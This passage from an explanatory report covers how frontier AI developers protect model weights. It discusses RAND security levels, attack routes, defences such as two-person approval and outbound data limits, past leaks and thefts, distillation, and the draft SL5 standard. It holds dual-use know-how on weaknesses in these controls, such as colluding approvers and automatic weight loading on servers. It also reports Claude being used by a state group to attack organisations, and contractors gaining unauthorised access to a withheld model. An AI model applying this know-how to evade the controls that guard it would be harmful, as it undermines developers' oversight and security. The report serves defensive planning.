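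Two dozen sources can't show what share of thousands of employees hold this view, and sources who want their company to slow down have a reason to talk to a reporter. The motive may also be commercial, since saying its best model is too powerful to sell makes a company sound far ahead. But that would be an odd thing to advertise here, because the article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading and Mills warned that the problem could significantly slow the AI boom.

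The report is also evidence that staff and executives see the risks differently. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Coxon, by contrast, described executives who were privately afraid. Both accounts could be true of different executives. Staff who fear losing control of a model may have no view about whether spies could steal it.

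### An update with assumed numbers

An outsider can use a simple calculation to combine evidence of this kind and see which assumptions matter. Suppose the outsider starts with even odds that a company's executives believe AGI is a few years away. The outsider thinks weak security is 80% likely if the executives don't believe this, and still 60% likely if they do, because of competition and the difficulty of the work. After seeing weak security, the outsider should lower the probability that the executives believe it from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%.

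Now suppose the company withholds a profitable model as too dangerous. The outsider thinks a believing company would do this 30% of the time and a disbelieving one 5% of the time. The chance of belief becomes

(0.43 × 0.30) / (0.43 × 0.30 + 0.57 × 0.05) ≈ 82%.

Withholding the model is stronger evidence of belief than weak security is of disbelief. The outsider thinks a developer is six times as likely to withhold the model if it believes AGI is near, but only a third more likely to have weak security if it doesn't. None of these numbers was measured, so the table varies them a few at a time.

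| Assumptions | After weak security | After withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43% | 82% |
| Start at a 20% chance of belief | 16% | 53% |
| Start at an 80% chance of belief | 75% | 95% |
| Weak security 40% likely under belief, 90% under disbelief | 31% | 73% |
| Weak security equally likely either way | 50% | 86% |
| Withholding 20% likely under disbelief | 43% | 53% |
| Withholding 30% likely under disbelief | 43% | 43% |

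The result depends most on the chance that a company would withhold the model even if it didn't believe AGI was near. With the other numbers unchanged, belief stays more likely than not only if that chance is below 22.5%. For Mythos, 5% seems too low, because a company with no view about AGI could still have restricted a powerful hacking tool to protect its reputation or save computing power. At 15%, the probability of belief would be 60%.

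The calculation also assumes that each new piece of evidence is independent of the last, once you know whether the executives believe AGI is near. If the outsider treats Anthropic's training delay as a second, equally strong signal, the estimate rises from 82% to 96%. But if Anthropic restricted Mythos and delayed training as parts of one campaign to look responsible, the estimate should stay close to 82%, because the delay adds very little new evidence.

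## How well model weights are protected and what has been stolen

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that, according to two people familiar with the matter, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs but not capable states. Four days earlier, Amodei had announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run, partly to guard its weights better.

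Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Assessors working from outside can be wrong in either direction. They may give a company no credit for defences it keeps secret, and they may also miss that half the engineers have an exemption from a control that looks good on paper. Anthropic has less reason to object to the scale itself, since RAND thanked Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, for contributing to the study that introduced it. (RAND also thanked Anne Neuberger, who now says the companies should have to do much more.)

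The objection hardly affects whether Anthropic's protections would stop states, because the company says they don't cover capable ones. It matters more for whether Anthropic reaches SL3. RAND's SL3 covers insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out, so the company could fully meet its own standard and still fall just short of RAND's.

The newspaper's sources rated only two companies, and no comparable public rating exists for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google might do better than those two, since it rebuilt its internal network after Chinese hackers breached it in 2009.

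### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the report's appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It still excludes from that scope sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them). Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

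The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, said that stopping sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of their technical skill. The company's security standard therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

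Anthropic gave three reasons in August why weights are becoming harder to protect:

- It keeps adding computing power from providers whose own security varies.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers are becoming more capable.
- As it gets harder to misuse or copy a model through the ordinary service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The third reason means that some safeguards increase the need for others. A foreign developer that can cheaply collect answers from a company's model has less need to risk a break-in. Once the company checks its customers' identities and blocks mass collection, the same developer may decide that a break-in is worth the risk.

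Both editions list ten controls. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. This is reasonable, because attackers could use the caveats to find weaknesses. It also means outsiders can learn which defences exist but very little about how complete they are.

### How an attacker could get in

RAND sorted its 38 routes to a model's weights into nine types:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
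- using an employee's genuine login details
- undermining the system that decides who has access
- getting round that system altogether
- exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI systems and the software they run on
- reaching data or networks that the company believes it has closed off
- entering a building or tampering with equipment
- compromising a supplier
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

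An attacker needs only one of the 38 routes to work. If a company blocked each route with 98% reliability and the routes were independent, an attacker who tried them all would have a 1 − 0.98³⁸, or about 54%, chance of succeeding. At 99.9% reliability, the chance falls to about 4%. Real routes aren't independent, since a good defence or a careless administrator may affect several at once.

Getting in is usually only the first step, however. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides attacks into six kinds covering three stages. An attacker first gets in through an employee's device, a supplier, an office or a cloud service, then has to turn limited access into access to the weights, and finally has to get the data out. If an attacker had a 54% chance of success at the first stage, 30% at the second and 20% at the third, the chance of completing the theft would be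 0.54 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 3%. This is why companies build several layers of defence instead of relying on keeping every attacker out.

### The main defences

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 in 2025. One of the most important is two-person approval, which means a single stolen account is no longer enough to get the weights. An employee who needs them must identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires after a limited time.

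How much a two-person approval rule helps against a spy agency depends on who chooses the second person. Suppose 500 employees can approve requests and the agency controls two of them. If the system picks an approver at random, the second spy will receive the first one's request only about once in 500 attempts. If the person asking can choose, the two spies can approve each other's requests every time. The rule also applies only to people who request access. The servers that answer customers have to load the weights automatically, so an attacker who takes over one of them may never need to make a request.

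A list of allowed software stops anything else from running on an employee's computer. It is stricter than ordinary antivirus software, which looks for programs known to be bad and misses new ones. But an attacker who tampers with a program on the list can still bypass this control. Anthropic claims only that the list and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware".

A hardware key is a small device that protects against fake login pages. It works only with the genuine site, so an employee who falls for a copy has no code to give away. It helps less if the attacker already controls the employee's computer and waits for them to log in. Anthropic therefore makes people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, and its systems block sensitive operations from outside approved networks even when the login details are valid.

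Network separation is meant to keep an intruder who breaks into one part of a company, such as the marketing department, from reaching the training cluster. The strictest version is an air gap, which means having no connection to outside networks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights behind an air gap. That would be easier for a model used only in research than for one that millions of customers use over the internet.

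OpenAI has published less about its controls, but the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that it had moved much of its most valuable technology onto isolated systems, scanned employees' fingerprints at some doors and blocked unapproved internet connections. The two companies use the same kinds of defence, but neither has published enough detail for an outsider to say whose are better.

### Slowing the data down

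The defence most specific to AI is a limit on how fast data can leave a developer's systems, which works because model weights are so large. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic called its own version of this limit experimental.

| Speed limit | Two-terabyte model | Copy compressed to a quarter of the size | 100-kilobyte research note |
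|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | Under a tenth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | Under a second |

Customers need far less bandwidth than a thief copying the weights, because text is small. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second. That would serve 3,000 people at once with 100 tokens a second each, which is faster than anyone reads.

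The limit helps only if the company notices the theft before it finishes. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2024. At that speed of detection, a company would usually notice a theft that takes 18.5 days in time to stop it, but would often notice one that takes 4.6 days too late. State hackers can stay hidden for far longer. US agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, which would be long enough to finish the theft under even the slowest limit in the table.

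An intruder could also use several outbound connections at once, so the company has to limit their combined traffic, not just the traffic on each one. A thief with physical access to the machines doesn't need the network, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal weights unnoticed. It hasn't published the rate they now allow. At that time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had estimated the standard would require. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next tasks, so some employees or systems were still exempt from some of the rules.

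### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights, including attempts by corporate espionage teams. Critics have argued that Anthropic can't have met this requirement, because its models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Employees of those companies have physical control of the machines, and some of them could probably find a way to copy the weights. Google also competes directly with Anthropic. If its employees count as possible corporate spies, Anthropic would have to protect the weights from people who maintain the servers.

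One Anthropic employee replied publicly that the standard does cover partners' staff who can reach the machines but aren't allowed to see the weights, and thought Anthropic was highly protected against them. The employee also said that putting an attacker out of scope doesn't mean the company would dismiss a theft. This was a personal impression from someone who had no part in the official decision and didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

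Anthropic requires those partners to have security equivalent to its own, including access approvals, protection against insiders, logs and regular test attacks. This is a sensible answer if the partners comply and Anthropic can check that they do. In August 2026 Anthropic warned about providers of uneven maturity, which gives the critics some support, although a provider can be weaker than Anthropic would like and still meet the standard.

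The two sides agree on most of the facts. They disagree about how much protection "highly protected" requires against the owner of the data centre, and the standard doesn't give a number or a test. External auditors have examined parts of the programme, and some of Anthropic's security certifications required audits, but those certifications cover security in general and don't test whether a cloud provider's engineer could copy a model. Without a published test of that, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic kept its promise.

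An older complaint is that Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. That complaint is about whether the promise was strong enough, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic kept it.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's weights. This was also true in December 2025, the cutoff for the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

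This silence is only mild evidence that no theft has happened, since the public might never hear of one. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that some state has stolen frontier weights, and thinks there is a 20% chance the public would have learned of such a theft. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 44% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5)). The claim by the Harris brothers' insiders that states regularly steal weights remains unconfirmed.

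Weights have leaked from companies outside the group that people usually mean by frontier developers, and in one case from inside it:

- In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that generates stories and pictures, and its image models soon appeared online.
- In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.
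- In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer that had received an early copy.

Meta and Mistral had each shared their model weights with outsiders before they leaked, so neither leak shows that an attacker could breach the developer's own defences. Meta could ask websites to take LLaMA down, but it couldn't get the weights back.

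### What people have taken instead

Methods have proved easier to steal than weights. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. If they were right about the hacker, someone without a state's resources was able to read OpenAI researchers' internal discussions.

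The best-documented theft is from Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, the engineer whose case Aschenbrenner cited, copied confidential files to a personal account. The files described the specialised chips in Google's AI supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still at Google, he became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

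Google had given Ding access to what he took, so he needed no zero-days. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files before uploading it, which helped him escape notice. The files were too small for a limit on outgoing data to have stopped him. Google discovered the main theft only months after he had finished.

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI, another American company.

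In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in a release of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Rivals could study how the product works and see unannounced features, but the file contained no model weights. The accident is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, which are too large to include in a software update by mistake.

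People have also gained access to a running model without permission. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that no one had reached any weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

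The contractors never had the weights, so Anthropic could end their access by cancelling a key. But for two weeks they had access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, and they got that access through a supplier, without attacking Anthropic's own defences.

Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. This was a test rather than a theft, because it was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies pay people to find flaws before criminals do. It still suggests that AI can help people attack AI companies.

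### Attempts and preparations

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would probably continue to. These applicants would enter as ordinary employees, so network perimeter defenses would do little against them. Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. The article also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room.

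AI has made it easier to attack many targets at once. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. The AI did most of the work, and the group got into a few of its targets. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic argues that the main danger is that AI lets attackers work faster and against more systems with fewer people, not that it invents new exploits in bulk. Companies can therefore no longer count on being safe because few skilled hackers have time to attack them.

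Developers have responded by hiring from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and since August 2025 its head of corporate security has been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Constantin takes these details from the *Financial Times*, which relied partly on a person familiar with each company's plans. Anthropic's hiring suggests that it is working on insider threats, even though its published standard excludes the most dangerous ones.

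### What distillation obtains

A rival that can't steal the weights can still try distillation, by sending the model many questions through ordinary accounts and training its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about distillation.

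If each of those exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total about 64 gigabytes, roughly 3% of a two-terabyte model. A rival needs even less than that. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the rival collects around 10,000 or more transcripts and its model improves at programming, hacking or biology. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent this kind of copying, because the answers are what customers pay for.

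A rival that trains its model on another model's answers gets examples of what the original does, but not the weights or the methods that produced them. The rival still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it, and it learns most about the kinds of task it asked about. Researchers in Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style much better than its accuracy.

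Distillation works better when the answers include the reasoning, because a rival can train its model to follow the same steps instead of having to work out the method itself. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, many with the reasoning written out, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics.

Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning. Anthropic shows customers a summary of it and, for Claude Fable 5, also has a smaller model paraphrase much of what Fable writes between its actions. To test this protection, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts with and without it. The protection clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately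 trying to get round them. The paraphrasing also means that honest customers see less of what the model was doing when something goes wrong.

A distilled copy also comes without the original's safeguards, since the rival chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. In the hands of terrorists, a good distilled copy could therefore be nearly as dangerous as stolen weights. The difference is larger for a state trying to automate AI research, because a stolen model can immediately do everything the original can, while a distilled one may be weakest at the long, unusual tasks that research involves.

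### Protecting methods and discoveries

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect methods, and RAND warns that stealing methods could save an adversary years of work. The research note in the table can be sent out in less than a second at any of the speeds.

A method is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. This is why Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people had access to secrets that only dozens needed.

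Companies have begun to divide up their offices accordingly. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", areas closed to employees who aren't on a particular project, and it keeps meeting rooms for visitors apart from private ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit, Constantin reports. Dividing up OpenAI's online discussions in the same way would have limited what the hacker found on its forum in 2023.

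They would do much less to stop departing employees from taking knowledge to a rival. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can resign from one developer and start at another almost immediately. The law forbids taking documents or using trade secrets, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed. That knowledge can save a rival months, and it would be very hard to prove in court that the researcher had shared it.

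A developer's AI can also make discoveries that are worth stealing. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt the world's data. According to Mehta, US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both had software that could break certain encryption standards. The two companies and six others urged organisations to switch to newer encryption as soon as possible. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. An adversary that stole the discoveries could start reading that data without stealing or running the models that made them.

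## Whether protection against states can be ready in time

Outside assessors put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, about two levels short of what they would need if a leading state made stealing their models a top priority. A company can fix many weaknesses at SL3 within months by changing its software and rules. SL4 and SL5 also depend on buildings, chips and vetted staff, which can take years to arrange. A company may therefore have to start work on SL4 and SL5 long before it knows when it will have a model worth that much protection.

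### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND's list for SL4 includes everything it lists for the lower levels and moves several of the most important protections into hardware. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the weights also sit on isolated storage, and hardware limits how fast anything can leave, so an attacker who takes over the software can't raise the limit. RAND also calls for independent checks of the code on all hardware, staff computers as restricted as a Chromebook, no other devices near the storage, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip processing it.

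Anthropic has already adopted some of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts Anthropic's list of allowed software as an SL4 measure. The company's limit on outgoing data only partly meets that level, because it is enforced through the network rather than dedicated hardware.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Parts of SL4 may not have been ready either, since RAND asked for confidential computing at that level only "when available". A year or so later, Sella Nevo, who led the study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. He added that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top-priority operations.

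### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published the most detailed public plan for SL5 in March 2026. They plan for an attacker with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and also for one who may want to sabotage a model as well as copy it.

Their design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet, and staff use it for research and for running models internally. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and only the machines that have to read them. Code can enter an enclave only after testing and signing, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. AI systems can still run experiments in confined parts of the outer network. The last defence is a hardware limit on outgoing data, which should work even if nobody notices the attack.

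Each enclave has to fit in one building. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so anything too large for the limited connection has to travel on encrypted drives. This could be a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several sites. If an ordinary training run updated the model every ten seconds, the sites would exchange data 8,640 times a day, while a daily courier would allow only one exchange. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning could work with daily exchanges, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

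Most of the draft reprints controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and adds what SL5 would require. For example, under the catalogue, organisations must have two people approve certain actions but can choose which actions. The draft emphasises actions that involve protected weights or their encryption keys, and for any operation on the weights, one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group. Companies that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to change.

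The draft borrows its rules for buildings from those for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. These rooms normally have no windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone slipping in behind them. Shielding traps the faint radio signals that computers give off, which an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct data. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. An office in San Francisco can join the network if it meets the same rules, which matters for recruitment. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft, warned a year earlier that none of the engineers wanted to move to a data centre in the desert.

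Sites connect to each other through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of breaking each device, the chance of breaking both would be 0.25%. But both devices may use the same encryption method, and a flaw in that method would defeat both. This concern has become more practical since AI companies' unreleased models found weaknesses in some encryption. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that OpenAI and Anthropic saw no immediate danger to the public. A company designing a site for 2029 should still make sure it can replace the site's encryption.

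Government practices for staff are harder to copy. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that US security clearances take too long for AI companies and that many of their technical staff aren't US citizens. She also thought that dividing up information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Instead of clearances, the draft sets up a private vetting system with five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough against a state.

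Chips are probably the hardest part to speed up. The draft calls for AI chips that keep their memory private even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for this, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their products will withstand attacks on the hardware itself. Adding such features takes years, and customers have little influence once a design is finished. A company could avoid the wait by allowing only combinations of operations that it has proved can't leak data, but this would make its software harder to write.

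These delays explain why the first version of the standard covers mainly buildings, hardware and the organisation needed to vet staff. Suppose suitable chips take 36 months, a building 24, a vetting system 12 and the remaining software 6. A company that starts everything at the same time can finish in 36 months. It could put off the software for 30 months without finishing any later, but each month's delay in ordering the chips would delay the whole project by a month.

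### Whether 2028 or 2029 is soon enough

The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. It doesn't predict that any company will be operating at SL5 by then. The table assumes that a company decides to adopt SL5 as soon as the option exists, and compares an early and a late reading of the target with the developers' forecasts.

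| Forecast | SL5 running by July 2028 | SL5 running by June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research plausible from early 2027 (taken as March) | 16 months late | 39 months late |
| OpenAI: automated researchers by 2028 (taken as January) | 6 months late | 29 months late |
| Hassabis: even odds of AGI by the end of the decade (taken as December 2030) | 29 months early | 6 months early |

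If OpenAI's forecast means the end of 2028, a company on the early schedule would have five months to spare. The last row probably overstates the time available, because Hassabis was talking about full AGI with working robots, and AI could automate research before that. Anthropic's date is the earliest it finds plausible, so its row is closer to a bad case than to an average one.

The task force's organisers also think that, if nothing changes, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI automates AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that the effort was already about three years late. She said then that the aim was to have the option within three years, or by about mid-2028, so the draft's "2028/2029" may already be a small delay. Ladish thought some of the research might take five years. If it does,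 and it began when RAND's study came out in 2024, it would finish in 2029.

Partial security measures are useful even if full protection comes late. Suppose a state has a 5% chance each month of stealing the weights of a model that can do AI research. Over 16 months, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If partial measures halve the monthly chance, the total falls to 33%. Over 39 months, the same measures would lower it from 86% to 63%. The monthly chances are invented, but they show that partial measures reduce the risk by a larger proportion when the gap is short. Thiergart similarly said in her talk that companies could at least make an attack much more expensive.

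### Anthropic's trial of isolated networks

Anthropic has tested part of this, and its public record shows how such work competes with more urgent tasks. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier versions of its safety roadmap, contains every change to what the company called its "moonshot" security research. In February 2026, Anthropic listed seven possible projects, including a small mock-up of its research under extreme security, a study of confidential computing, a trial of continuous vetting for people in risky jobs, and an attempt to identify and protect its most valuable methods. It promised to begin one to three of them by 1 April.

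By 2 April Anthropic had begun two projects. One was the mock-up, which would include isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. An inventory of what the mock-up would need, with a first estimate of cost and time, was due on 15 May. The other would check that an AI's answers came from a particular set of weights, so that Anthropic could tell if an intruder had altered or replaced its model. This check protects against tampering more than theft.

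On 5 May Anthropic postponed the inventory to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on a broad programme of ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, one of the main protections in SL5, were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

The postponement was defensible, because ordinary security improvements help against every attacker, and an isolated network is little use if someone can log in with someone else's password. But Anthropic postponed work on the systems that take longest to change, and a delay of four and a half months there is hard to make up later.

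In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the mock-up. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to test how much productivity would fall, and examined the systems that would take longest to adapt to isolation. It had also compiled the inventory and begun implementing the controls listed in it. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". That sounds more hopeful than its view in May, although running a finished model is easier to isolate than a whole research programme.

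According to the update, Anthropic also did not focus on the physical security in the original plan, because it gave priority to other work. It published no figure for lost productivity, though measuring that was one of the project's main purposes, and it didn't mention the promised estimate of cost and time. The second project was more complete. A prototype now checks outputs during normal use, and Anthropic signs all text its models produce or process internally. This has caught one harmless fault so far.

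Anthropic then removed the research goal from its roadmap, and the public version has no dated goal for isolated networks. The main remaining security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to that goal, as it prepares to build more of its own. The deadline is some months after the earliest date Anthropic finds plausible for automated research.

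OpenAI's head of security, Google DeepMind's former head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security all contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Less is public about what OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions some evidence that OpenAI is taking steps like Anthropic's, but in less detail. Google has an advantage because it designs its own AI chips and doesn't have to persuade a supplier to add security features. But Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind's written plans recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

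### Costs in money and research time

Nobody has published a full estimate of what SL5 would cost, and the available figures measure different things. Ladish guessed a third of an AI company's budget, but said his guess was poorly calibrated. Nevo, who mostly had the government in mind as the builder, wrote that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, but gave no breakdown. Large AI data centres cost billions without special protection, so the extra cost of security could be most of his figure or a small part of it.

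Even the whole amount might be affordable. If SL5 facilities cost $50 billion, that would be less than 6% of the $900.9 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic listed in November 2026. But to meet the standard, a company may have to hold back other models or leave some chips unused, which could cost more than the construction. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals for US national security, recommends a small trial of running models securely to test whether it is feasible and how much it costs, which suggests that neither is well known.

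There is better evidence of what it costs to improve ordinary security quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, the one for which it postponed the inventory. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. At an assumed $1 million per engineer a year, three months of the engineers' time would cost about $38 million, and the delayed products probably cost much more. The effort reduced the number of accounts with access to weights and blocked outgoing traffic by default, but it did not make Anthropic secure against capable states.

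The lost research time could matter more than the money. If strict security slowed research by 20% for two years, it would set a developer back about five months. Slowing research by a third would set it back eight months. IAPS estimates that China is seven or eight months behind the American frontier, so the larger slowdown could erase the whole lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace without stealing or imitating American work. If they depend on American work, security would slow them down too.

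Nobody outside the companies knows whether 20% is a reasonable guess. Some controls barely slow anyone down once they work, such as requiring a second person's approval for an action that people rarely take. A network with no internet connection, however, could slow researchers down all day. Anthropic's measurements would be the most useful evidence, and it could probably publish a rough percentage without helping attackers.

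### Protecting the most dangerous internal models first

A company that can't protect everything in time could begin with the models that would do the most harm if stolen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this "differential security". The company would list all the models it uses internally, including versions without safeguards and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. An automated check would pick out those that need a full assessment. The company would then give at least roughly SL4 protection to any model that posed more risk than its best public model.

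Protecting an internal model is easier than protecting every copy of every model. It doesn't have to serve millions of customers, so the company can keep it on fewer machines and cut more of its connections. The company also learns which controls are unbearable before it applies them to everyone. Anthropic's plan to run models in isolation is a step toward this. Nevo also wanted to start with small sites that could run models but not train them, and suggested using these sites in an emergency to hold a model whose danger became clear only after training.

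Extra protection would do little for some of the models on the list, though. A version without safeguards usually has nearly the same weights as the public version. If a state can steal the public version from a server that handles customer requests, it can train away the refusals itself and won't need the version in the better-guarded building. The proposal makes the most sense for models that can do things the public ones can't.

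Even for those, the benefit may be temporary. If a company guards a new model at SL4 for six months and then sells access to it from servers at SL3, it has delayed a capable thief by six months. That delay could still matter a great deal if the company uses the model to build its successor in the meantime. A company might also choose never to sell access to a model that automates research.

Such a model would be difficult to isolate because it needs code, data and many experiments. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the strongest model stays in the enclave and sends out only high-level plans, which less capable models carry out. The plans would be small enough to pass through the limited connection, but they would also be worth stealing, so this approach protects the weights better than it protects the discoveries.

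OpenAI accepts the principle in part. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its "Critical" level or that the company expects will reach it, whether or not it plans to release them. This leaves out internal models that are more dangerous than anything on sale but still below "Critical". OpenAI might also never test some internal versions closely enough to learn whether they are "Critical". Applying the rule to any model more capable than the public ones would close much of that gap, and OpenAI could do this without waiting for SL5 technology.

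### The July 2026 research agenda

Companies and governments also have to choose which security research to pay for. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts to rank the options, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. Fourteen people scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. Cost-effectiveness weighs importance against effort and against how much work others are already doing. "Cost" includes the difficulty of coordination as well as money.

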